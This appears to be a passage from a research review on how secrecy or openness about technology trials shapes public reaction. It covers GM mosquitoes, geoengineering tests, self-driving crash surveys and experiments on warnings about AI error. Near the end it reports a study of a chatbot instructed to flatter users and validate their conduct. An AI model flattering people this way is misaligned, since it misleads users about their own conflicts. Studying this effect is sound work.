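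Most scientists and campaigners abroad learned of the releases only in autumn 2010, a year after they began. Oxitec held a press briefing in London that November. Cayman News Service's *GM mosquito trial strains ties in Gates-funded project*, a reprint of an article in Science, reports that the news surprised opponents and many researchers in the field. *GM mosquito wild release takes campaigners by surprise* (2010) reports that biosafety experts also expressed concern.

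The strained ties were with the biologist Anthony James's project to fight dengue. Scientific American's *The Wipeout Gene* reports that James had received $20 million, largely from the Gates Foundation, and had given Oxitec $5 million of it to build mosquitoes whose females cannot fly. A partner has reason to worry about even a harmless surprise release, because campaigners may then suspect every team that works with the same company.

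The government had made a short film about the project, but little other information had circulated among islanders, according to Cayman News Service's *Mosquito boss says GM project is safe* (2010). One reader of the site complained that a newspaper notice nobody noticed did not count as consultation. Cayman News Service's *Cayman mosquito release was act of “colonialism”* reported that the British campaign group GeneWatch had called the release an act of colonialism. Bill Petrie, who directed the mosquito unit, answered that people had nothing to fear and that the trial had reduced mosquitoes without chemicals.

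Nobody reported an injury from Oxitec's 2010 release, which had already ended by the time of the outcry. Secrecy, or at least a lack of publicity, had let the company finish its trial, but it also damaged relations with colleagues and gave campaigners a lasting grievance.

The next release on the island was announced in advance and met more organised resistance. In 2016 opponents bought newspaper advertisements and asked for a postponement, while Oxitec and the mosquito unit accused them of misleading people, as Cayman News Service's *Scientists hit back at anti-GM mosquito claims* (2016) reported. Publicity did not necessarily cause the opposition, since the quiet release of 2009 may have contributed to the suspicion and the 2016 plan was for millions of mosquitoes. The unit ended the releases in 2018 without giving reasons. GMWatch, which campaigns against the technology, attributes this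 to the project's failure in *Caymans research unit to stop releasing GM mosquitoes* (2018).

### Salt spray in Alameda

The clearest case of a backlash without harm comes from Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay. University of Washington researchers wanted to learn whether spraying sea salt into the air could brighten ocean clouds, so that they reflect more sunlight and cool the planet. In spring 2024 they tested a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They sprayed on six days between March 26 and April 5, for less than three minutes at a time.

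The city government learned of the test from the news, and Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft complained that she had first read about it in the New York Times. According to the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024), officials ordered a halt because the experiment violated the museum's lease, and had no indication at that point that the spray had threatened anyone's health. Consultants hired by the city later found that it posed "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife. On June 5 the council nevertheless voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume.

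The council members gave more than one reason for their vote, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. Malia Vella objected that approving the test afterwards would reward the researchers for not disclosing it. The mayor said the researchers had not made a convincing case. Most of the public speakers opposed the experiment, and some objected to any attempt to manipulate the climate. Secrecy was therefore one of several causes of the vote, but the safety finding shows that physical danger was not a major one.

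Sarah Doherty, who led the programme, told the council that her team had believed it met regional permit requirements and had wrongly assumed that the museum's arrangements with the city covered the test. This may be true, but it is an incomplete explanation, given the university records that Hiar (2025) obtained for *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*. Before a meeting with museum officials in August 2023, somebody on the project texted that they should "avoid scaring them overly". That November, a public relations adviser told the team not to mention the Alameda study to a visiting NPR reporter. NPR says the researchers discussed it anyway.

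The museum's deck stayed open to visitors during the test. The team had shared its plan with scientists at two federal agencies, and donors also knew about it, but the people with the power to refuse the test had not been told.

Hiar's records also revealed that, if the Alameda test had succeeded, the team hoped to brighten clouds over a much larger area, 3,900 square miles of ocean. The university answered that its researchers had mentioned possible ocean tests in scientific papers, but few Alameda residents would have read those. The secrecy was still producing new reactions more than a year after the test ended. In August 2025 the US environmental regulator, the EPA, publicly noted that the team had not previously disclosed the larger experiment.

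At the council meeting in June 2024, the mayor asked about the technology and "where it's leading to". Like scholars who regard technology as a social experiment, she was concerned with more than the machine on the deck. The consultants had assessed only the spray, so their finding did not address her question.

The researchers thought the episode had lost them support. Nine days after the vote, Doherty wrote to colleagues that access to federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". Sikina Jinnah, an environmental studies professor, called the lack of local engagement a serious misstep. But David Keith, who had helped lead a similar project at Harvard, argued that scientists would do no controversial research if they needed broad agreement first.

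### Quiet successes and open failures

Other climate experiments support both Jinnah's and Keith's views. In *Taking it outside*, Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022) studied 21 of them to learn who opposed them and why. Six of these cases show that openness and acceptance are only loosely related.

| Experiment | Who knew beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Release of reflective particles, Russia, 2008 | Russian authorities | Campaigners did not visibly react; foreign scientists distanced themselves |
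| E-PEACE, off California, 2011 | Fellow scientists, as ordinary research on clouds | The team finished; other scientists later criticised how it had described the work |
| SPICE balloon test, Britain, 2012 | The public, with a review panel and consultation | The team cancelled it before launch |
| Ocean fertilisation, Haida Gwaii, Canada, 2012 | The local indigenous community, which voted for the loan that funded it | The team finished; an international outcry followed and the company dissolved |
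| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef, 2020 | The Australian government and the area's indigenous custodian | The team finished the first phase; campaigners responded late |
| SCoPEx balloon test, Sweden, 2021 | The public, but without agreement from the indigenous Saami | Harvard suspended it before launch |

SPICE is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that openness protects a trial. The researchers planned only to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, and they agreed to let an outside panel judge the project against five criteria. The trial was still cancelled. Campaigners took credit, but the researchers attributed the cancellation to their late discovery that somebody on the project had applied for a patent on part of the equipment. If they are right, a conflict of interest damaged the project, as Wilson's shares had damaged the Gelsinger trial, though SPICE's conflict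 came to light before anyone was exposed to anything.

SCoPEx announced its plans publicly but did little to consult the people who lived nearby. Its own advisory committee recommended wider discussion with society, but the Harvard team considered that recommendation too vague and restrictive. The Saami Council then objected that nobody had sought an agreement with the Saami.

On Haida Gwaii, the neighbours had been asked and the local council had issued permits. But Russ George, the entrepreneur who promoted the scheme, had wrongly promised that the community could sell carbon credits to repay its loan. The objections came from outside the community after the experiment, when campaigners told journalists that it had broken international guidelines. People who thought the ocean was everyone's concern gave little weight to local consent.

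Low and colleagues use the term "camouflage" for avoiding such trouble by describing an experiment as something less contentious, such as basic science or reef protection. The description may also simply be accurate. The Australian team avoided the word "geoengineering", but its aim was to protect coral, as it said, and it had obtained permission. The Russian and Californian experiments went ahead with less disclosure. Low and colleagues consider it unclear whether camouflage works, partly because campaigners sometimes connect an experiment to geoengineering years later.

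An open trial can also survive a dispute. In 2009 German ministries paused Lohafex, a German-Indian experiment in ocean fertilisation, after campaigners complained. Independent reviews found in its favour, and within weeks the scientists had collected their data. Like Swiss Post, they could cite outside experts when they restarted.

### The missing cases

Somebody wrote about all of these cases, so hidden trials that never came to light are missing. Some invented numbers show how much this can distort a comparison of secrecy with openness.

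Suppose companies run 100 harmless trials in secret and 100 in public. Journalists discover ten of the secret trials, and eight of those cause an uproar. Twenty of the public trials also cause an uproar. A company planning a trial therefore faces an 8% chance of an uproar if it keeps the trial secret and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A historian who collects the known cases would find an uproar in 80% of the secret trials and 20% of the public ones, and would conclude that secrecy is riskier, because the 90 undiscovered trials are missing from the record.

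Both calculations are correct. The historian's figure describes what happens once people discover a secret, while the company's includes the chance that they never do. The historian's 80% may be too high, since journalists are more likely to write about a discovery when somebody is angry. The company's 8% leaves out the size of the uproar and the harm to others in the field, which the Alameda researchers and Oxitec's partners both had reason to worry about.

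Sociologists who study protest have the same problem. *Movement Emergence and Success* argues that choosing major movements to study inevitably exaggerates how common movements are, and that researchers should instead compare communities "at risk" of protest, whether or not any protest happened. McAdam and Boudet did this in *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, starting from communities where companies proposed environmentally risky energy projects, and found very little opposition overall. Opposition like Bonython's may be just as unusual among places where companies have tested drones.

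Low and colleagues screened 44 experiments and chose 21, mainly because they had met visible controversy, though they included some that were quiet at first and later became contentious or influential. Their cases are good evidence about how disputes develop, but the share that ended in cancellation is a poor guide to the risk of cancellation for a typical experiment. Their history of ocean fertilisation gives a rough idea of the uncontroversial experiments that this selection leaves out. Scientists carried out about a dozen such experiments between 1993 and 2005 without concerted opposition, and protests grew only in 2007, when a company announced a far larger one.

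The count also depends on when a researcher looks. The Grand Cayman release would have looked like a quiet success in early 2010, but by December it was a scandal.

A fairer history would begin with a list of trials drawn up before anyone knew how the public would react, perhaps from flight authorisations, ethics approvals or permits to release modified organisms. OPB's request for the Pendleton incident reports was a small step towards this, and it revealed crashes that few people had heard of. But such a list would include only trials that needed approval. Uber filed nothing with Arizona before or during its tests in Tempe, so the list would have left out the trial that killed Elaine Herzberg.

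## Surveys taken before and after self-driving crashes

Most of the reactions in the case histories came from regulators, campaigners and journalists. Surveys also reach people who never sign a petition or attend a council meeting, and pollsters have regularly asked Americans about self-driving cars since 2016. The results can show whether opinion changed after a crash, but it is much harder to tell from them whether people reacted worse because they had not known about the trial.

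### The AAA series

The best-known surveys come from the motoring association AAA, which asks US drivers whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle or be afraid to ride in one, and counts unsure drivers separately. In 2016, three out of four drivers were afraid, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Finds Americans Afraid of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). The last column of the table leaves out unsure drivers.

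| Survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Afraid, among those with a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | 80% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 88% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 82% |

The unsure figures for 2022 and 2024 are what remains after subtracting the other two answers.

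Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that fear of self-driving cars fell from 78% to 63% during 2017. In March 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and another fatal crash involved a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. AAA telephoned 1,014 adults on April 5–8 and found that fear had risen to 73%. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* gives the margin of error as four points. With margins of that size, a difference of more than about six points between two surveys is unlikely to be due to chance, so the ten-point rise was probably real.

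It is less clear that the crashes caused all of the rise. The 15-point fall during 2017 was larger, and no comparable event explains it. Four of the five results from 2016 to January 2019 lie between 71% and 78%, and the exception is the one just before the crashes. People may have been warming to the technology until the crashes frightened them, or the late 2017 survey may have come out low by chance and the next one would have been higher anyway.

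In March 2019, AAA gave two accounts of how attitudes toward self-driving vehicles had changed. In a press release, *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), it said that attitudes had "not rebounded" since the crashes. In a fact sheet, AAA (2019) said that feelings had stayed mostly unchanged over the years, with some fluctuation that probably depended on the news.

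The April survey also cannot separate the effects of the two crashes, which differ in whether the victim knowingly used the technology. A Tesla owner has bought a car with Autopilot and chooses when to switch it on, while Herzberg was a bystander to a test she may have known nothing about.

Fear rose most among millennials, then aged 20 to 37, from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). They had been the most accepting generation, so they had the most trust to lose, like Anna in the worked example, who believed her device was finished. But AAA did not ask whether they had thought the cars were finished or experimental, and a subgroup of a 1,000-person survey has a wide margin of error.

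### How long the 2018 rise lasted

In January 2019, ten months after Herzberg's death, AAA interviewed 1,008 adults by telephone and found that 71% were still afraid of self-driving cars. By 2022 the figure was 55%, lower than before the crash, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. At face value, the rise in fear lasted between ten months and four years.

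However, only 7% of drivers were unsure in April 2018, compared with about 30% in 2022. Among those who gave a definite answer, 78% were afraid in 2018 and 79% in 2022. The apparent recovery is therefore largely due to more drivers being unsure, and the share who would trust the car fell from 20% to 15%.

A change of method may explain some of the change in AAA's later figures. AAA used telephone interviews in 2018 and 2019, but by 2025 it was surveying 888 people from a panel meant to cover about 97% of US households, Kelley Blue Book reported. People who read a list of answers may choose "unsure" more readily than people talking to an interviewer. The rise lasted at least ten months, but the later figures cannot be used to tell when it ended.

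The AAA surveys show how much answers can change without a death as famous as Herzberg's. Fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than it had after the Tempe crash. AAA normally runs the survey early in the year, so the 2023 and 2024 results should fall on either side of the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Fear fell from 68% to 66% between those surveys, so if the crash frightened people in San Francisco, the national figures don't show it. Fear fell again in 2025, to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

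A second survey series kept its wording the same. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a survey that asks a national sample of about 1,800 to 2,200 people every summer how much they would trust each level of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust in cars that can drive themselves and comfort with robotaxis fell over the period. Trust in systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision rose, as did comfort with driverless trains, so people had not turned against automation in general.

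The charity suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have raised doubts. That is plausible, but the charity did not ask respondents what news they had seen.

It also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of the roughly 49 who had originally preferred a car that drives itself anywhere, 57% later chose a lower level of automation. This is weak evidence of disillusionment, because the group was small and people at the top of a scale can only move down. Nearly half of those who had wanted no automation later chose some.

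The charity's survey is particularly weak as a study of ignorance because it shows respondents a video explaining the levels of automation, then analyses only licensed drivers who say they understand at least something about them. The results therefore leave out the people most likely to learn about the technology from an accident.

### Learning of the technology from a crash

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla equipped with self-driving technology was in a fatal crash, but the news came out only on June 30. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed Americans about self-driving cars shortly before the news and again in mid-July, with more than 1,500 online respondents. Fortune reported that consumer interest dropped by about three points, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten, from 71–76% to 81–85%.

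With samples of that size, a three-point drop could be due to chance. Boston Consulting Group, which surveyed more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China that July, found no significant change in opinion since the previous year. Americans and Germans had become slightly less willing to ride in a self-driving car, and Chinese respondents more willing.

The rise in awareness is too large to dismiss in the same way. If news of the crash caused most of it, about one in eight of the Americans who knew of the technology in July had first heard of it because of a fatal crash, and had no earlier opinion to compare with their new one.

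A survey average can also shift because new people join the group being measured, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollster measures interest in self-driving cars only among people who have heard of them. Before a crash, 73 people in 100 have heard of them, and 60% of those are interested. The crash brings in ten more, of whom 35% are interested. Interest among all 83 is now 57%, three points lower, although the original 73 have not changed their minds. The drop comes entirely from people who first heard of the cars through the crash, but headlines would attribute it to the crash putting people off.

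Surveys taken only after a crash carry the opposite risk of making old opinions look like a reaction. In May 2017, ten months before Herzberg died, 87% of Americans wanted to require a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency, 83% favoured restricting the cars to their own lanes, and 56% did not want to ride in one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. If Pew had first asked these questions in April 2018, the same answers would have looked like a backlash. But support for strict rules came before the crash, when many people had not yet formed an opinion based on experience.

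### Pittsburgh, where the tests were visible

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, and residents soon saw them every day. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed people about sharing the streets with the cars. *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) reports 321 responses from its members and 798 from the public. *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) reports 795 responses, gathered eleven months after a car using the same Uber technology killed Herzberg.

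About 60% of the 2019 respondents said the death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with self-driving cars, 37% said their opinion had worsened, and almost 3% said it had improved. About 70% approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground and 19% disapproved, which BikePGH considered no significant change from 2017. Respondents still felt safer around the test cars than around human drivers, slightly more so than in 2017.

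Oddly, over a third reported a worse opinion while approval of testing hardly changed. People may misjudge how their opinions have shifted, especially when a question reminds them of a death. They may also have been thinking about Uber, since BikePGH concluded from the written comments that the death had lowered opinion of the company and its handling of the case more than opinion of the technology.

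One respondent blamed the human operator and Uber's poor procedures and thought no worse of self-driving cars. Others objected that Uber had blamed the victim, or accused it of releasing a darkened video to make her look invisible. BikePGH printed these comments without checking the accusations, but the complaints are mostly about honesty and responsibility, as theories of risk and trust would predict. These people had known about the trial all along, so openness about a trial does not protect a company that people believe to be evasive about an accident.

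Some of this distrust predates the crash. In 2017, the most common criticism was about how companies answered complaints. A cyclist reported that a test car's mirror had hit them while passing, and that Uber denied it. BikePGH had started the survey partly because residents had nowhere to report such encounters, or to say how they felt about "being included in a potentially dangerous experiment". Knowing about a trial evidently does not satisfy people who cannot get an answer from the company running it.

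The respondents wanted information more than restrictions. In 2019 they split evenly between yes, no and not sure on limiting test cars to 25 mph and on requiring two safety drivers. But they overwhelmingly wanted companies to disclose what their cars could not do and to report safety incidents to the authorities, even when the law did not require a police report.

BikePGH's data are not enough to show that people who know about a trial take an accident better, even though Pittsburgh stayed calm while fear rose ten points nationally. Respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey on BikePGH's website, in its emails or in the news, and nearly half of those in 2019 were members. The invitation, *Take our 2019 Survey about sharing the road with Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), mentioned Herzberg's death, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about it. Pittsburghers also hoped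 for jobs in a new local industry. Almost everyone surveyed knew about the tests, so there was no uninformed group to compare them with.

### Seeing, riding and living nearby

In BikePGH's 2017 survey of the public, 16% of those who had cycled alongside a test car disapproved of the testing, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among BikePGH members, about 10% disapproved in both groups. BikePGH concluded that experience increases acceptance, but a four-point gap between groups of roughly 400 people could easily be due to chance.

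Riding in a driverless car seems to make a much larger difference. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Overall, 71% would be uncomfortable. In 2017, 56% did not want to ride in one, but the two questions differ, so the figures do not show a trend.

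People who have ridden in self-driving cars also differ from the general public. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 for *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* and found that about 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. The share was 18% among people with graduate degrees and 3% among those with some college education. People who already liked the idea were presumably the first to book a ride, so some of the gap in Pew's survey must have existed before anyone got into a car. A one-off survey cannot show how much.

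Comparisons between cities have the same problem. InsideEVs reported that about 30% of parents in areas served by Waymo would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents elsewhere. But Waymo chose where to operate, and its cities differ from the rest of the country in many ways. In what appears to be the same survey, conducted in March 2026 with 2,081 people, 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 42% would still refuse if the cars were completely safe. If people predicted their own behaviour correctly, many who reject robotaxis do so for reasons that no crash or safety record would affect.

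Familiarity with self-driving cars has not made Los Angeles residents confident in their safety. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, and only 9% considered self-driving cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), it was unclear whether residents distrusted Waymo's technology or the human drivers around it. Respondents rated driverless rides as safer from harassment than rides with a driver.

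Attitudes to a company and willingness to use its product can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. A survey that asks only about riding or only about the brand would miss one of these changes.

### What would isolate the effect of ignorance

The AAA surveys measured a change in the whole public, both people who had known about the tests and people who had not. If, hypothetically, a third of the public had not known, very different reactions in the two groups could have produced the same ten-point rise.

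| | Rise among those who knew | Rise among those who did not | Rise overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance makes no difference | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ignorance makes the reaction worse | 5 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Ignorance softens the reaction | 14 points | 2 points | 10 points |

AAA could not have distinguished drivers who knew the cars were being tested from those who did not. Its 2019 fact sheet lists what it wanted to learn: whether drivers feared riding in the cars, which uses they would accept, and whether they expected most cars to drive themselves in ten years. It does not list whether drivers knew about the tests.

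A pollster could find out whether people knew about the tests by asking one extra question, "Before today, did you know that companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads in your area?" It would also help to ask how they knew, since reading an official notice is different from happening to see a strange car. Separate questions should cover the car's safety, the company's honesty, willingness to live near the tests, and support for regulation.

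A crash makes the tests widely known, and some people will then wrongly remember having known about them before. Pollsters therefore have to ask people beforehand whether they know about the tests, then survey the same people after a crash and compare how opinions changed among those who knew and those who didn't. Batur and Pendyala's survey comes closest to this design. They sorted respondents by whether they had heard of robotaxi services, seen a self-driving car or ridden in one, and 81% had heard of the services. If they repeated the survey after a serious accident, they could compare the reactions of the other 19% with everyone else's. But someone can have heard of robotaxi services without knowing that a company is still testing its cars on their street.

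The survey would also have to be large. Suppose that 30% of people had not known about the tests and about 70% of all respondents are afraid. With 1,000 new respondents before the crash and 1,000 after it, the increases in fear in the two groups would have to differ by about nine percentage points to stand out from chance. With 8,567 each time, as in Batur and Pendyala's survey, about three points would be enough. Interviewing the same people twice would make smaller differences detectable at either sample size.

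People who know about local tests probably read more news and may care more about technology, so they might react differently to a crash even if they had never heard of the tests. A large sample would not remove this bias. A fair comparison group would be people who were just as likely to know but happened not to. Cities could create one by sending letters about a trial to households along the route in random order over several months, naming the company and explaining where to find its crash reports. If an accident happened halfway through, researchers could compare households that had received the letter with those still waiting for it.

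Researchers would also need luck, since serious accidents are rare and one might not happen in a given city during those months. Minor crashes are more common, but people may not care enough about them for a difference to show. The letters would also test only the effect of forewarning. To learn how people react when they discover that a company has deliberately hidden a trial, researchers would need a company that had hidden one and a survey of local residents taken before they found out.

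## Experiments on warnings, bad news and the word "experiment"

Experimenters, unlike pollsters, can choose who hears about a trial. They can warn half of their participants that a machine may fail, then let everyone see it fail. Because chance decides who gets the warning, a later difference in trust should come from the warning and not from how closely people follow the news. However, researchers can only arrange small failures, such as a robot fetching the wrong drink or a program giving bad advice.

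Operators can be open in several ways. They can give a forewarning, telling people before any failure that a system is experimental or may fail. They can report a failure themselves after it happens. They can also call what they are doing an experiment, though some psychologists think this word alone puts people off.

### A wrong drink and a bad assistant

Robotics researchers took an early interest in forewarning because they expected robots to keep making mistakes for years. In *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010) showed 317 people online a video of a service robot, then an illustrated story in which a person asks the robot for a can of Coke. In most versions the robot brings a Sprite, and in half of those it has warned the person beforehand that it might have trouble telling Coke from other sodas.

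Participants trusted the robot much less when it made a mistake. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 3.81 for a robot that brought the right drink and 2.86 for one that brought the wrong drink and did nothing to make up for it. Across all the versions with a mistake, trust averaged 3.01 if the robot had given a warning and 2.73 if it hadn't, so the warning prevented roughly a quarter of the loss of trust. The warning also made the robot seem more competent, perhaps because people think a robot that can detect its limits is cleverer.

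The warning did not make participants expect Chris to be more willing to use the robot again (2.97 against 2.94). Some robots also responded to the mistake by apologising, offering the soda for free or offering to try again. Apologising or offering to try again raised Chris's expected willingness to return, but none of the three responses significantly raised trust.

People in that study only read about a failure, whereas Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, had people use a flawed program. It was meant to spot meeting requests in emails, and the researchers set its accuracy at 50% because people in a pretest had expected about 75%. They tried three ways of preparing users: a dial showing the 50% accuracy, examples of how the program decides, and a slider that let users choose between more detections and fewer.

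In a first experiment with 150 recruits, the dial lowered the accuracy people expected by more than ten percentage points, though they still expected higher accuracy than they would get. In a second, 400 recruits handled 20 emails with the program's help. Preparation raised acceptance from 5.25 to 5.40 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was statistically significant only with the version that rarely raised false alarms and therefore missed many real requests. This is weak evidence, because the effect appeared in one half of the data but not in the whole. Kocielnik and colleagues had also excluded the groups that received several kinds of preparation at once, because those groups differed from the others before the experiment began.

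The kind of error mattered more than how people were prepared for it. People rated the version that raised false alarms half a point more acceptable than the one that missed requests, and judged it 13 percentage points more accurate, although both were right half the time. Users only have to glance at a false alarm, but they have to type in a missed meeting by hand. An operator who warns only that "the system may make errors" leaves out this difference, which may be what users most need to know.

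### Wrong advice

Newer experiments measure what people do as well as how they feel. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease. Their task was easy: they judged whether each tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A fictitious AI suggested a diagnosis for each sample and was always wrong about one type, with cells split 40 to 60.

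In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. On the samples where the AI gave bad advice, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. The first group did significantly better than the third, but only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase, and the first two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The data therefore support a narrower claim than Vicente and Matute's conclusion that operators should stress the risk of error instead of the rate of success.

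Afterwards, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was about 17%. The students who had been given no figure came closest, at 22%, yet they followed the bad advice most often. Knowing that the AI made mistakes evidently did not help them identify the bad advice.

The second experiment, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. People who read it went along with the AI's mistakes about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for people who read only that such systems can reduce human error. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that received the warning but no advice from the AI. Among people who did get advice, the warning made almost no difference, with error rates of 32% with it and 35% without it. The group without advice made errors on 4% of the same samples.

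Vicente and Matute still see a benefit in the third experiment, because after the AI was switched off, the unwarned participants made significantly more errors than those who had worked alone, and the warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage either. The same warning worked well in one experiment but had little effect in a nearly identical one.

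In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested 131 people and found no benefit from urging caution. Participants sorted geometric shapes into types, or judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated, first alone and then with a supposed AI adviser. The adviser's accuracy started at 90%, dropped in steps to 45%, and later returned to 90%. One group received neutral instructions, and the other was urged to stay cautious and to decide for itself when to rely on the AI.

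The researchers used a statistic called d′, which is zero for someone who is guessing, to measure how well people told the two categories apart. Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the sceptical group. The sceptical group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the neutral group 46%. If anything, the sceptical group did slightly worse because they made less use of good advice. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the one with the shapes in a laboratory, showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

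Peters and Scharlau's experiment is a weaker test of forewarning than it seems. The neutral group had also heard that some errors might occur, so the experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one. Peters and Scharlau point out that they gave their instruction only once, at the start, whereas in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced people's overreliance on a chatbot.

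What happened to people's trust is harder to establish. In their discussion, Peters and Scharlau write that trust fell as the advice got worse and did not recover, although people went back to using the advice as much as before. In the abstract they write that trust rose, and their tables do not settle the matter. Whichever way the ratings moved, distrust changed slightly more in the neutral group than in the sceptical one, as one would expect if a warning makes a failure less surprising.

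### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments. Each of its 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a sycophantic chatbot, one instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

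The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by a standardised difference (d) of 0.11 to 0.18. In 100 random pairs of one warned and one unwarned person, the unwarned person would be the more trusting in about 53 to 55 pairs, compared with 50 if the warnings had no effect. People also said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again.

The warnings hardly changed the effect of the flattery. Warned participants were as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label affects what people think of the chatbot when they stop to consider it, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which the labels did not change. They also mention that people tend to think such warnings apply to other people.

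For public acceptance, the drop in trust is the more interesting result, because the participants had not seen the chatbot fail. It had only flattered them, which few people experience as a breakdown. The experiment therefore comes close to showing how much trust an operator loses by issuing a warning when nothing visibly goes wrong. The loss was small and affected two kinds of trust. Participants rated how well the chatbot performed, which corresponds to competence trust, and how moral it was, which is closer to honesty trust. The moral rating fell slightly more, which is unsurprising because the warning said that the chatbot would agree with people who are wrong, whereas a warning about a mechanical fault such as bad brakes would not suggest dishonesty.

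*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that warnings can also backfire by making an AI look honest. The evidence is thin. In the study, 52 people rated short passages of advice with and without disclaimers, and the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect. The claim about honesty rests on written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Participants who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who had seen one, so these ratings are a poor measure of its influence. The idea is plausible, since Lee and colleagues' robot also gained from admitting its limits, but it needs a better test.

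### The comparison that is mostly missing

Few experiments include all four groups that researchers need to find out how warning people affects an operator: people who saw a failure, with and without a prior warning, and people who saw no failure, with and without a warning.

| | Warned, failure | Not warned, failure | Warned, no failure | Not warned, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
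| Kocielnik and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vicente and Matute | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Peters and Scharlau | Yes | Mild warning | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, but hard to notice | Yes, but hard to notice | No | No |

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) comes closest to a full design, which would vary both the warning and the accident. Its large randomised experiments varied a prediction program's stated accuracy and the accuracy people then saw in practice. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people observed. But a program that predicts a little worse than advertised is very different from an accident. Vignette experiments, in which people read an invented story and react to it, would suit self-driving cars well, but ones that vary both the warning and the crash are very hard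 to find.

The missing group matters because an operator has to warn everybody, including the many people who will never see a failure. Suppose a warning raises trust by 0.28 points after a failure, as in Lee and colleagues' story, and lowers it by an invented figure of 0.10 points when all goes well. The warning then raises average trust only if more than about one encounter in four ends in failure. For a machine that fails once in 100 encounters, the warning would raise average trust only if it lowered trust by less than about 0.003 points when all goes well.

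Other things matter besides average trust. The few people who experience a failure are the ones who talk to journalists, and an operator may owe people a warning whatever its effect on their opinions. But the calculation shows why a company with a fairly reliable product might prefer to keep quiet, even if every experiment found that warnings reduce the loss of trust after a failure.

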